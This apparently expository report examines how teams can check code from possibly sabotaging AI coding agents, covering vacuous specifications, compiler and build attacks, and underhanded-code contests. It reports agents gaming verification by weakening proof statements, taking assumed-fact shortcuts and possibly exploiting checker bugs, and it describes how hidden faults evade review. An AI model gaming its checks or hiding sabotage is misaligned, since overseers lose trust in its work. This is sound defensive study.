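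An algorithm designed in good faith can also turn out to be weak. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) distinguishes errors in implementing an algorithm from mathematical flaws in the algorithm itself. Anthropic researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affects no production system at present, but it would not invalidate a proof that a program implements HAWK correctly.

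The practical answer is probably for a team that uses coding agents to make such choices itself. It can approve a short list of algorithms, constants and libraries, and use a tool to reject code that uses anything else. This doesn't show that the approved choices are strong, but it prevents an agent from quietly picking a weak one, the kind of trick the Underhanded Crypto Contest invited people to attempt.

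### Too much time or memory

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, went down for 34 minutes in July 2016 because of one post. The post contained about 20,000 spaces in a row, and the site used a search pattern to remove spaces from the ends of lines. These spaces were not at the end of a line. The search therefore started at the first space, read through all the others, failed, started again at the second space, and so on. The number of steps was

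20,000 + 19,999 + … + 2 + 1 ≈ 200 million

The site's engineers fixed the fault by replacing the pattern with a few lines of ordinary code. The original code gave the right answer and always finished, so a proof of correctness and termination would not have caught the fault. Dafny's termination check proves that a loop eventually ends, even if that would take a thousand years.

The missing property is a limit on the number of steps, such as "at most ten for each character of input". A programmer can state this in a contract by adding a counter that goes up with every step and requiring its final value to stay within the limit. In the fee procedure from the previous section, the variable *k* already counts the rounds, and the invariant proves that there are exactly *n* of them. For machine code, AbsInt sells a separate analyzer, aiT, which computes an upper bound on running time. Airbus has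 used it because flight control software has to complete each cycle on time.

Testing also catches slowdowns better than it catches most other faults, as long as the slowdown affects a whole class of inputs. If doubling the length of the input makes the program take four times as long, something is probably wrong. Such a test would miss a slowdown that occurs only on a single planted trigger, but a proved limit on running time would rule it out.

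Some libraries remove the problem by design. Rust's `regex` guarantees that, for a given pattern, search time grows at most linearly with the length of the text. It is also the library that returned `b` instead of `zabb`, so a guarantee about time does not rule out a wrong answer.

### A maximum that can always be zero

Writing a specification doesn't help much if it permits nearly everything. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, illustrate this with a procedure that should return the largest number in a list. In Dafny, their example comes to something like this:

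```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int)
{
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

A predicate is a named statement that is true or false for given values. Despite its reassuring name, this one requires only that the result not be negative. For the list [5, 3, 7], the procedure returns 0 instead of 7. The verifier replaces `result` with 0 in the postcondition, obtains 0 ≥ 0, and accepts the procedure for every possible list.

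A proper specification needs two statements about any list that isn't empty:

```
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures  result in nums
  ensures  forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= result
```

The two postconditions are that the result is in the list and that no entry is larger than the result. For [5, 3, 7], the first alone would allow 5 and the second alone would allow 1,000, but together they allow only 7. In general, any two answers that met the specification would be equal, because both would be in the list and neither could be smaller than the other.

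A solver can test whether a specification leaves a saboteur any choice of result by looking for an input with two different answers that both satisfy the postcondition. If it proves that no such input exists, and every input has some valid answer, the specification completely determines the result. It may still require the wrong result, and many programs have several acceptable answers. A route planner, for example, may find two equally short routes.

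Even specialists write loose properties when they want a short example. Maaz and colleagues illustrate their method with a sorting function and test that each entry of the output is no larger than the next. A function that always returned an empty list would pass this test.

### Three levels of "verified"

Vempaty and colleagues separate three questions that a single "verified" label hides:

- Does the verifier accept the code?
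- Does at least one postcondition mention a predicate or function from the separate specification file?
- Does the specification capture what the user wanted?

The zero-returning `Max` passes the first two levels and fails the third. A simple program can check the second level in under 10 milliseconds by reading the code, but the third is harder to check. One method, Post2Exe, turns the postcondition into a program and runs it on both right and wrong answers. If the program accepts a wrong answer, such as 0 for [5, 3, 7], the specification is too weak.

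Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system to see how much the first two levels differ in practice. In that system, a language model solves a programming task in Dafny and a tool then translates the solution into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of short programming tasks, with ten attempts at each task. The last two columns give shares of the accepted attempts.

| Task set | Attempts | Accepted by the verifier | Any postcondition | Postcondition tied to the specification |
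|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The most likely reason is the example that the system gave the model. The example had no postcondition, and it listed the expected results in statements that Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. So for most attempts, passing verification showed only that the code was well formed and would terminate, not that it did the task. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single verification number, not the system they reproduced.

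They also warn that a missing reference doesn't prove that a specification is empty. A postcondition such as `r == 2 * x` constrains the result without naming any predicate, while a predicate that is always true would count as a reference without constraining anything. The warning applies to few of the HumanEval attempts, though, because 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition.

On HumanEval's ordinary tests, 92.6% of attempts passed. On a stricter set of tests for the same tasks, only 1,270 of the 1,640 attempts passed, so at least 355 of the 1,625 that the verifier accepted, more than one in five, were wrong. The model was presumably trying to do the tasks properly.

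Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, VCG, in which separate agents write the specification, the code and the proof. About 27% of the accepted components in an early internal audit had failed the second level, so they made VCG enforce it. All 18,008 verified components in the study passed. Yet some of the finished programs still failed hidden tests, meaning tests that the agents had not seen:

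| Rust task set | Fully verified programs | Failed hidden tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 | 11.48% |
| VeriContest (LeetCode part) | 1,545 | 229 | 14.82% |

These failures could have come from a weak specification, errors in translating Dafny into Rust, or mistakes in the tests themselves, and the study doesn't separate these causes. It also used only one model, which newer models have since outperformed.

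Another of its results may matter more for sabotage. Of the VeriContest programs, 1,316 were verified and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of those, or 40.7%, passed a fuller set of checks that included whether the preconditions and postconditions matched the task. The code in the rest was apparently right, so most of them probably failed because of a faulty specification. This does little harm if the author is honest, since the code works. But a specification that is too weak would also accept some broken programs, and a hostile author could submit one.

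### Claims about nothing

A specification can also fail by ruling out every input. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from *FaithformBench*, a study of models that translate informal mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave one model a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. In its Lean version, the model declared *x* to be a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them equals 5. The statement therefore covers no cases, and Lean accepts a proof of it.

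If no input satisfies a procedure's precondition, the verifier accepts any body, because there is no case in which the body could be wrong. Any call to the procedure from verified code would fail verification, but if all the calls come from outside that code, verification won't reveal the problem. The team can easily check for this: they can use a solver to find an input that satisfies the precondition, or run the precondition on a few typical inputs.

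All the specially trained translation models in *FaithformBench* made silent changes of this kind, and the ones that were best at translating correct statements made the most. This is probably a side effect of learning to produce true statements. It is a problem in a tool that is supposed to report what somebody else's code claims.

### Looking for logic faults without a specification

Most software has no formal specification, so a team may want to search for logic faults directly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) treats a logic bug as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. The study covers both previously reported logic bugs and the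 search for unreported ones.

This result is good news for teams that can't afford an elaborate system, and it fits the trend of stronger models needing less help. But as with a scanner, the code may still contain a fault when the model finds nothing. Bugs that developers once made by accident are also easier to find than faults that a capable agent has disguised. And if the reviewing model is a copy of the one that wrote the code, it may overlook the same things.

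False alarms are the other problem. Maaz and colleagues' agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 Python packages. They reviewed 50 by hand and judged 56% to be real bugs. When they had a model rank the reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were real. That is far better than the 12% for CodeQL, Infer and Cppcheck in the study of C code described earlier, although the software and the kinds of bug were different.

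One report concerned a function that computes the date of Easter. The agent found years in which the result was not a Sunday and judged the function wrong. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can also use the older Julian calendar. Maaz and colleagues concluded that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is right.

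Some program-specific rules are precise enough to test without much debate. Drescher's example is site isolation, the browser feature that keeps one website's data away from other websites. Once testers have a way to recognize a breach, they can use random testing to search for one, much as they do for crashes.

### Who should write the specification

In 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads development of Claude Code at Anthropic, described having Claude Opus 5.5 write formal versions of the code in the company's toolkit for building agents. The model used Lean, and sometimes TLA+, a language for modeling systems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. According to Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, some people who replied concluded that verification now requires only a prompt, while others said that nobody knew what such proofs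 verified.

Tolmach and Klaus call the critics half right. They accept that the bugs were real and think the method is excellent for finding more. Their objection is to treating the result as proof that the code is correct. If a model writes the formal version of the code, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, both "can go quietly wrong". They want a mechanical translation from the code to its formal version, so that the proof is about the actual program, and a specification that somebody has examined. They cite several studies in support:

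- When researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that runs on several servers, it returned essentially a published description of Raft, the general method Etcd uses. The model passed every check and had little to do with Etcd's own code.
- In the same project, the models that leading AI systems wrote scored almost 100% on syntax and about 46% on matching the real code.
- An agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.
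- Specifications that language models wrote for Verus sometimes accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

These were all accidents, and newer models may cause fewer of them, but better models don't solve the problem of trust. Tolmach and Klaus note that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving, even without intending harm. A malicious agent could do the same.

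Letting one agent write both the code and the specification therefore makes sense for finding bugs but not for deciding whether to accept untrusted code.

A second model could write the specification from the user's request without seeing the code, so it could not shape the specification around a particular fault. VCG uses separate agents in roughly this way, but they all run on the same model, so they may misread a request in the same way. A model could also judge whether the specification is faulty. If one judge misses a quarter of the faulty specifications, two independent judges would both miss only a sixteenth. Two copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, so the gain from using them would probably be much smaller.

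*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* proposes a compromise in which a model writes down its assumptions about the code and a tool tests them on many inputs. Writing them down turns vague assumptions into statements that a person can read, and testing exposes the false ones. Testing can't expose a statement that is true of the sabotaged code but too weak to rule out the sabotage, like the one in the maximum example.

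Some specifications exist before the agent starts work, like the tests and the zlib standard behind Anthropic's proofs. These are the safest to use where they are available, because an untrusted agent did not help write them. An official specification can still be untrustworthy, as Dual_EC_DRBG shows. Where no specification exists, the team may have to create one. matklad argues that anyone who designs a reliable system has a duty to give it an oracle, and a team could reasonably ask for one before it lets an agent write the code.

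That leaves people to write the specification, and they are slow and forget requirements. For example, before anyone can prove a queue correct, somebody has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether the program can run out of memory, and which steps other threads can interrupt. Tolmach and Klaus point out that seL4 took years of expert work on specification. Few teams will spend that long on an ordinary business application.

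It would probably work best for models to draft specifications and for people who understand the product to approve them. Besides reading the specification, these reviewers can ask an independent model to plant faults in a copy of the code and see which ones break the proof, as in the trial with the Python interpreter. Each fault that leaves the proof intact points to something the specification doesn't cover, and the reviewers can then decide whether it should.

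A specification doesn't need to cover everything at once. A full specification of an online bank would be enormous, but a few short rules cover much of the worst damage: who may log in, who may see an account, and what must happen before money leaves it. A bank employee who has never written a proof can tell whether those rules are right.

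## Assumptions about the language, the compiler, the build and the tools

Suppose a bank's staff write exactly the right rules, and a verifier proves that an agent's code follows them. The bank can still end up running a program that breaks the rules, because the proof is usually about a text file and the bank runs machine code. Between the two come an editor, the definition of a programming language, a compiler, a build system and the verifier itself. Together with the processor and the operating system, they make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the verdict to hold. Researchers or attackers have shown that the assumption at each of these layers can fail:

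| Layer | What the verdict assumes | Main defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Reviewers see the same program that the tools read | Reject invisible control characters |
| Language | The tool models every feature the program uses, and in the same way as the compiler | Ban the features it leaves out; prove that the code has no undefined behavior |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source prescribes | A verified compiler; a comparison using a second compiler |
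| Build | The shipped program comes from the reviewed source | Reproducible builds from that source |
| Tools | "Verified" means that a complete proof passed | Tests of the tools; a list of what each proof assumes |

### The text that a reviewer reads

Unicode, the standard most software uses to store text, includes invisible characters that set the direction of writing. People need them to mix Arabic or Hebrew with English. Editors apply these characters when they display a line, but most compilers used to accept them in comments and quoted text without acting on them, so text could appear on the screen in a different order from the one the compiler read. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) demonstrated the problem in 12 programming languages, including C, Java, Python and Rust.

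A sound analyzer reads the same characters as the compiler, so its result applies to the real program even if the code looks different on screen. The danger is in text that a person approves by eye, such as a contract, the label on a secret or an assumption about an input. If the postcondition on screen differs from the one the verifier reads, a successful proof establishes a rule that nobody approved.

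A simple defense is for the compiler to reject these characters, and Rust's developers released one that does so by default on the day the finding became public. They had also searched every package version ever published in Rust's main registry and found the characters in only five packages, none of which used them maliciously, according to the Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021). The C compiler GCC added a warning in version 12, which one of the warning's two developers described on Red Hat Developer (2022). Critics pointed out that examples of the trick had circulated since 2017.

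Boucher and Anderson also recommend that build systems scan for the characters, which protects code in languages whose compilers don't. A team should include its specifications in that scan. Few specifications need to change the direction of writing, so the scan can reject these characters even in Lean files. A ban on everything outside the English alphabet would be impractical there, because Lean files are full of mathematical symbols. Letters that look alike in different alphabets cause a similar problem, and Rust's compiler warns about those too.

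### Features that analyzers leave out

An analyzer also needs a model of the language, and for popular languages that model is usually incomplete. Livshits and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, wrote that they knew of no realistic whole-program analyzer that didn't make unsound choices on purpose. A typical tool, which they call "soundy", has a sound core that covers every branch and every possible value in ordinary code, but it treats a few difficult features as if they did much less than they can.

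The best-known of these features is `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs any piece of text as code. If a program downloads some text and passes it to `eval`, almost anything could happen next, so a fully sound analyzer would have to raise alarms about nearly everything that follows. A practical one may instead behave as if `eval` did nothing, unless it can work out the text in advance. Other languages have similar gaps:

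| Language | Features that analyzers commonly leave out |
|---|---|
| Java | Reflection, which picks classes and methods by name at run time; code loaded at run time; parts written in another language |
| JavaScript | `eval`; the `with` construct; property names computed at run time |
| C and C++ | Conversion of other values into pointers; `setjmp` and `longjmp`, which jump between functions |

These features are common. Livshits and colleagues noted that very few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval` completely. An analyzer that ignores reflection may skip most of a large Java program such as the Eclipse editor, and it could report no problems because it examined so little of the code.

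Astrée avoids much of this problem by accepting a narrower class of programs. A team can similarly ban features that the team's analyzer doesn't model from an agent's code. A text search will find direct uses of `eval`, and a run-time setting that disables `eval` also blocks indirect uses.

Existing software is harder to handle because it already uses features the analysis can't model. Smaragdakis, who co-wrote the soundiness article, describes an alternative in lecture slides called "defensive" analysis, which guarantees everything it infers but infers nothing about code it can't model. The team then knows which parts of the program have no guarantee and can have reviewers check them.

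### Undefined behavior in C

The C standard leaves the effect of many errors undefined, including reading through a null pointer (one that points to nothing). A compiler may assume that such errors never happen and simplify the program accordingly. Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2016), in *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection*, discuss a case from the Linux kernel:

```
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
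if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

The first line reads through the pointer `tun`, and the second tests whether `tun` is null. The programmer put them in the wrong order. Reading through a null pointer is undefined, so GCC treated `tun` as non-null after the first line and removed the test. The mistake looks minor in the source, where the test still comes before the code that does anything dangerous, but removing the test made it a way to gain control of the machine.

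A sound analyzer that checks for null pointers raises an alarm at the first line, but a reviewer may see the test on the next line and dismiss the alarm. The dismissal would be correct if C worked the way most programmers think it does, but the compiler implements it differently.

Wang and colleagues tested six safety checks of this kind on 12 compilers, and each was removed by at least one compiler. Several compilers removed checks even at their lowest optimization level. The researchers then built a tool, Stack, that runs an optimizer twice, first without optimizations that exploit undefined behavior and then with them. If only the second run removes a piece of code, the compiler probably interprets the program differently from how the programmer meant it. Stack found 161 new bugs that developers confirmed and fixed, though like other scanners it can miss bugs.

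Compiler settings offer a second defense. Popescu and Lopes (2025), in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*, identified 18 ways in which the compiler LLVM exploits undefined behavior, and added an option to turn each one off. These optimizations made very little difference to speed across 24 programs totaling 7.3 million lines, so a team can turn many of them off for an agent's C code. Popescu and Lopes warn that this is not a complete fix, because a program that writes outside an array remains unpredictable whatever the settings.

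The best protection is to prove that the program has no undefined behavior, because the compiler then has none to exploit. C and C++ have hundreds of undefined cases, so the team needs to know which ones its analyzer covers. Safe Rust is meant to have no undefined behavior, though `unsafe` blocks can introduce it.

### Compilers that insert code

A compiler could also add malicious code. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described this danger in 1974, after a security evaluation of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made it famous ten years later in a prize lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He explained how a compiler could insert a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. It could also copy this behavior into each new version of itself that it compiled, so the compiler's source code could be clean. According to *Countering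 Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), Thompson's demonstration also subverted the disassembler, which people would have used to inspect the machine code.

No analysis of source code can detect sabotage that a corrupted compiler adds to the programs it compiles. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source doesn't help either, because the corrupted compiler does the recompiling.

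Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gave the first detailed account of a test that works, which uses a second compiler. In the simplest case, *C* is the suspect compiler, *S* is its supposed source code, and *T* is an unrelated compiler for the same language. The tester takes three steps:

1. Compile *S* with *T*. The result, *C*₁, is a working compiler.
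2. Compile *S* again, this time with *C*₁. Call the result *C*₂.
3. Compare *C*₂ with *C*, bit for bit.

*C*₁ and an honest *C* have different machine code because different compilers produced them. But both behave as *S* specifies, so they must produce the same output from the same input. *C*₂ is therefore identical to *C* if *C* is an honest compiler that compiled itself from *S*, and differs from *C* if *C* contains something that isn't in *S*.

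Wheeler proved this with an automated theorem prover and applied the test to four compilers, including GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. The proof assumes that *T* compiles *S* correctly and that compilation gives the same result every time. *T* may be slow, and could contain malicious code as long as none of it affects this test. To defeat the test, an attacker therefore has to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. A timestamp in the output can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch doesn't prove an attack.

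A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to examine the source. Finding a suitable second compiler can also be difficult. Coding agents have probably made it easier to write one, but a team that suspects a model of sabotage shouldn't use that model to write it.

Most compiler faults are ordinary bugs, and proof is the best defense against them. CompCert's theorem states that if a source program has no undefined behavior, the compiled program behaves as the source prescribes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) cites a test of 11 compilers that found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. None of those 11 was in the optimization passes that CompCert's developers had proved correct. The unproved parts of CompCert still belong to the trusted base. So does the OCaml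 compiler that builds CompCert, and CompCert's proof therefore doesn't rule out Thompson's attack.

### From reviewed source to shipped program

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, investigated why remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. The cause was a backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. It let anyone with a particular key run commands on an affected server. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but hardly any production systems.

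Linux distributions build xz from an archive that the project publishes with each release. In the backdoored release, the archive contained a build script that was not in the public repository. During the build, this script added the backdoor as machine code taken from files labeled as test data. An analyzer run on the repository's C code would not have found the backdoor, because it wasn't in that code. AI agents have since proved parts of the decoder in liblzma, the library inside xz, memory-safe. Those proofs are about the C code, so they would also hold for a release with a backdoor like this one.

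A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets the same program, bit for bit. Several people can then build the program independently and compare the results. To make a build reproducible, developers have to remove everything that varies from one build to the next, such as the date a compiler writes into its output or the order in which a machine lists its files.

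Reproducible builds would have exposed the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, if someone had rebuilt the program elsewhere. Investigators found in 2020 that attackers had altered the code on the company's own server during the build, so a clean rebuild from the stored source would have produced a different program. But rebuilding xz from its published archive would have reproduced the backdoor. To catch it, someone would have had to build from the repository instead, or check that the archive's contents matched the repository.

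Reproducible builds also don't expose a corrupted compiler that everyone uses, because everyone gets the same corrupted program. Wheeler's test covers that case, and it requires reproducible compilation.

Coding agents often have permission to edit build scripts and add dependencies, and most analyzers don't examine either. A careful team would build from the approved version of the source, on a machine the agent can't change. It would also have a person approve every change to the build scripts and every precompiled file.

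### Bugs around verified code

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. All three keep copies of data consistent across several servers, which is notoriously hard to program. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
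| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are impressive because users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs in one year in four comparable systems without proofs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but as in CompCert, the bugs were outside the proofs.

Most of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in the connecting code, where programmers had made wrong assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's server, for example, deleted its old backup before the new one was on disk, so a crash in between lost data. Another bug let a client insert extra commands into a single request. In most cases, the connecting code, the specification and the auxiliary tools together totalled only a few hundred lines, so Fonseca and colleagues could test them thoroughly. Their toolkit detects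 13 of the 16.

The tool bugs are more alarming. IronFleet's build tool read the verifier's output to see whether the proof had passed. If the underlying solver crashed, the tool stopped reading before the crash message and reported success. It would then accept any program, even one that asserted something false. The solver did crash, because IronFleet's distribution included the wrong version of some library files. In another case, a user who interrupted the verifier saw a report of no errors.

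None of this involved the logic of the proofs. Fonseca and colleagues recommend building tools that report failure whenever anything unexpected happens, and regularly testing them with programs that should fail. A team can include one deliberately false claim in every verification run and reject the whole run if the claim passes.

A saboteur might exploit a bug like the one in IronFleet's specification. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and the server contained code to ignore the second copy, but the specification didn't require this. The researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification. In a bank, the same change could make a server process one withdrawal twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, so they added a comment to explain it.

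Fonseca and colleagues suggest that verified code is so reliable because it fails only when the code has a bug and the specification or the verifier has another bug that hides it. Two honest mistakes rarely line up this way. But the argument assumes that the mistakes are independent, and a saboteur can deliberately write a bug that a flaw in the specification or the verifier will hide. The researchers also remark that correct verification tools matter even more if the programmer is an adversary.

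### What an auditor checks in a proof

The auditor doesn't need to read a machine-checked proof line by line, but does need to know what it assumes. Lean and Rocq each have a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, meaning every statement the system accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, which most mathematicians accept. If the list for the withdrawal procedure contained a fourth, such as "the remaining balance is always correct", the proof would be worthless. Unfinished proofs also show up in this list. In Dafny and Verus, the auditor searches for assumed facts and excluded code, the two shortcuts that agents took in the SPARK project.

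The theorem must also be the one the team approved. When agents verified Signal's code for Chaudhuri and colleagues, they could submit any proof, but the system accepted it only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. According to Keles, a program called comparator is becoming the standard way to make this check for Lean proofs.

Keles also reports that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider whether a language model found and exploited a bug in the kernel. Few human authors would have tried this. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker greatly reduces the risk.

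Programs written in Lean also rely on Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for them. Every Lean proof about a running program assumes that the runtime works. Testers found a memory error in the runtime while examining lean-zip, a compression library with proofs of correctness. They also found a fault in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no proofs.

The Ethereum Foundation ran into the same difficulty with a system from the company Succinct for producing cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly. People had described the system as formally verified. The foundation listed the components that the Lean proofs rely on and reported previously unknown gaps in the verification. It recommended that security specialists explain more clearly what such proofs cover.

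### Proofs about compiled code

A proof about the finished machine code removes the need to trust several of these layers. An odd language feature, an aggressive compiler optimization or a tampered-with release archive can change the machine code, but the proof is about the changed code and fails if the change breaks the property. The team only has to confirm that the file it installs is the one the theorem describes.

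Anthropic and Theorem took this approach for RISC-V processors, and Chaudhuri and colleagues took it for the ARM processors in most phones. In October 2026 the security company Zellic extended it to x86, the type of processor in most servers and many PCs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof about a complete Linux program, from the moment the system starts it until it exits. The program includes glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Leip believes this is the first published proof of its kind.

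Proofs at this level must cover far more detail. Before a simple C program reaches its first line, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as the smaller library that Anthropic and Theorem used on RISC-V. One of the routines that runs during this startup compares two strings. The RISC-V version has 14 instructions, 4 of them jumps, while the version that glibc selects on Zellic's processor has 316, 45 of them jumps. A person would be unlikely to attempt such a proof by hand. Zellic began the project only in mid-September, with AI models doing part of the work.

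The theorem covers every run, under several assumptions:

- The processor matches the one in Zellic's test machine.
- Linux behaves as the model describes and grants the program's requests for memory.
- Nothing outside the program interferes with it.
- The program runs as a single thread and contains all its libraries, whereas most programs load theirs at run time.

It also allows the program to crash or get stuck while glibc is starting up, before the programmer's own code begins.

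Keles agrees that such proofs reduce what people have to trust, and adds that one model of the machine can work for every compiled language. But he thinks this solves only a small part of the problem, because the models of the processor and of Linux are still huge and someone has to check them too. A proof covers every run, so a single mistake in a model or a definition can invalidate it, whereas a bug report describes one run that anyone can check.

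His larger complaint is about the phrase "formally verified software". He wants people to drop it and instead name the properties they have proved and list what the proof relies on. He argues that the phrase used to do less harm, because a proof took years and researchers staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile. Even so, both CompCert and seL4 turned out to have bugs. Now that AI has increased the amount of "verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, the phrase no longer carries that assurance.

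Keles is right about the phrase, and a team that buys or accepts verified code should insist on both lists. A smaller trusted base still helps, though. Leip, writing two weeks before Keles, points out that people need to check the proof checker and the machine model only once, and can then reuse them for any number of programs. For each new program, they need to check only its specification.

The gain is probably larger against sabotage than against accidents. An agent that writes an application controls the source text, the language features it uses and often the build scripts. It doesn't control the processor or the Linux kernel, and a careful team won't let it edit the models of them. If an untrusted AI system helped write those models, the team can test the processor model by running the same instructions on it and on a real processor and comparing the results.

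## The record of contests in hidden malicious code

Successful sabotage rarely becomes public, so researchers who want examples often turn to contests. Since 2004, programmers have competed to write underhanded code, which looks innocent but does something malicious. Most published entries come with an explanation of the fault, so researchers can study which checks would have caught it.

### The Underhanded C Contest

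Scott Craver, an information security professor at Binghamton University, ran the Underhanded C Contest from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. Each contest set a simple programming task and a harmful behavior to hide in the solution. According to the contest's *About* page, the main goal was to write code that "easily passes visual inspection by other programmers". Entries earned more points for being short and readable, and for faults that their authors could plausibly pass off as innocent errors.

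An entry that met all these criteria gave a reader no way to tell whether its author meant harm. Even Craver, who knew every entry was malicious, struggled with some. In *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open*, Craver (2014) recalled that more than 40 people entered in 2013, which was a lot to judge, especially since some entrants gave no hints about their bugs.

The tasks called for several kinds of fault:

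| Year | Task | Behavior to hide | Property that would cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Count the words in a text | Run much more slowly on some systems than on others | Running time stays under a stated limit |
| 2014 | Search messages for a secret surveillance order | Reveal who is under surveillance | The search doesn't change the user's data |
| 2015 | Compare a warhead's radiation with a reference | Report a match when the nuclear material is missing | The answer follows a stated formula |

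In 2014, Craver told entrants that their function should only read the user's data, then challenged them to reveal the surveillance by altering that data. A contract that let the function change only its own archive would have ruled out this attack, however well an entrant disguised it.

The Underhanded C Contest's *FAQ* concludes that programmers need more code review, and rejects the idea that the contest shows open-source software to be unsafe. The entries also support having reviewers spend some of their time writing down properties like those in the table.

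### Two files that disagreed about a type

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction, sponsored the 2015 contest. In its scenario, two countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads. Inspectors need to know that each warhead is real, but a radiation scan would reveal secrets about its design. The countries therefore let a computer compare the scan with a reference and report only "yes" or "no". Entrants wrote the comparison so that the country under inspection could get a "yes" for a fake. At the time there were no standards for writing or reviewing such software, according to the group's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*.

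Linus Åkesson won with a 66-line program, printed in full in *Faking Fissile Material* (Åkesson, 2016). *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) explains the fault. Two of the program's files used the same name for a number type, but the name meant an 8-byte number in one file and a 4-byte number in the other. One file passed a list of 8-byte numbers to a function in the other, which read them as 4-byte numbers. The function therefore read only the first half of the scan and distorted it so that large and small readings looked alike, which meant a fake containing a little real material could pass. Craver found nothing else in the code that looked even slightly suspicious.

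Some common checks would have missed this. The function read only half of the list, so a tool that looks for out-of-bounds reads would have had no error to report. Tests of the final answer could also have passed, because the rules required the program to reject ordinary mismatches. But the similarity score behind that answer would have been wrong for most scans, so comparing it with the score from a second implementation would probably have exposed the fault quickly.

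Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, lists 15 possible defenses against underhanded code. The winning entry reused a standard library name, which one of these defenses would forbid. Another defense is to choose a language with fewer misleading constructs. In Rust or Java, the compiler checks a call against the function's actual definition, even one in another file, so a mismatch like the winning entry's would not compile. A C compiler normally processes one file at a time and doesn't detect that two files disagree. The C standard leaves the behavior of such a program undefined, so a sound analyzer that reads both files together could justifiably raise an alarm. A team would need to confirm that its tool makes this check.

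About a third of the 2015 entries relied on a simpler fault. Some calculations, such as 0 divided by 0, have no defined result, and the computer stores a special value called "not a number". Any test of whether this value is above or below a limit comes out false, so a check for whether the similarity is too low does not trigger. Craver left most of these entries off the short list, in part because C programmers are wary of any division without a check for zero. Sound analyzers such as Astrée and Frama-C's Eva can treat an undefined result as a run-time error, so they would raise an alarm too.

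Going by Craver's explanations, four of the seven runners-up contain a run-time error that a sound analyzer could check for. One writes two bytes past the end of a piece of text, another runs a piece of text as if it were code, and two produce infinite or undefined numbers. The other three simply compute the wrong answer. One of these gives a false match if the computer's clock runs backward during the scan. No general rule about run-time errors covers that, and a specification would have to state what the program may assume about the clock.

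### Forty programs that miscount votes

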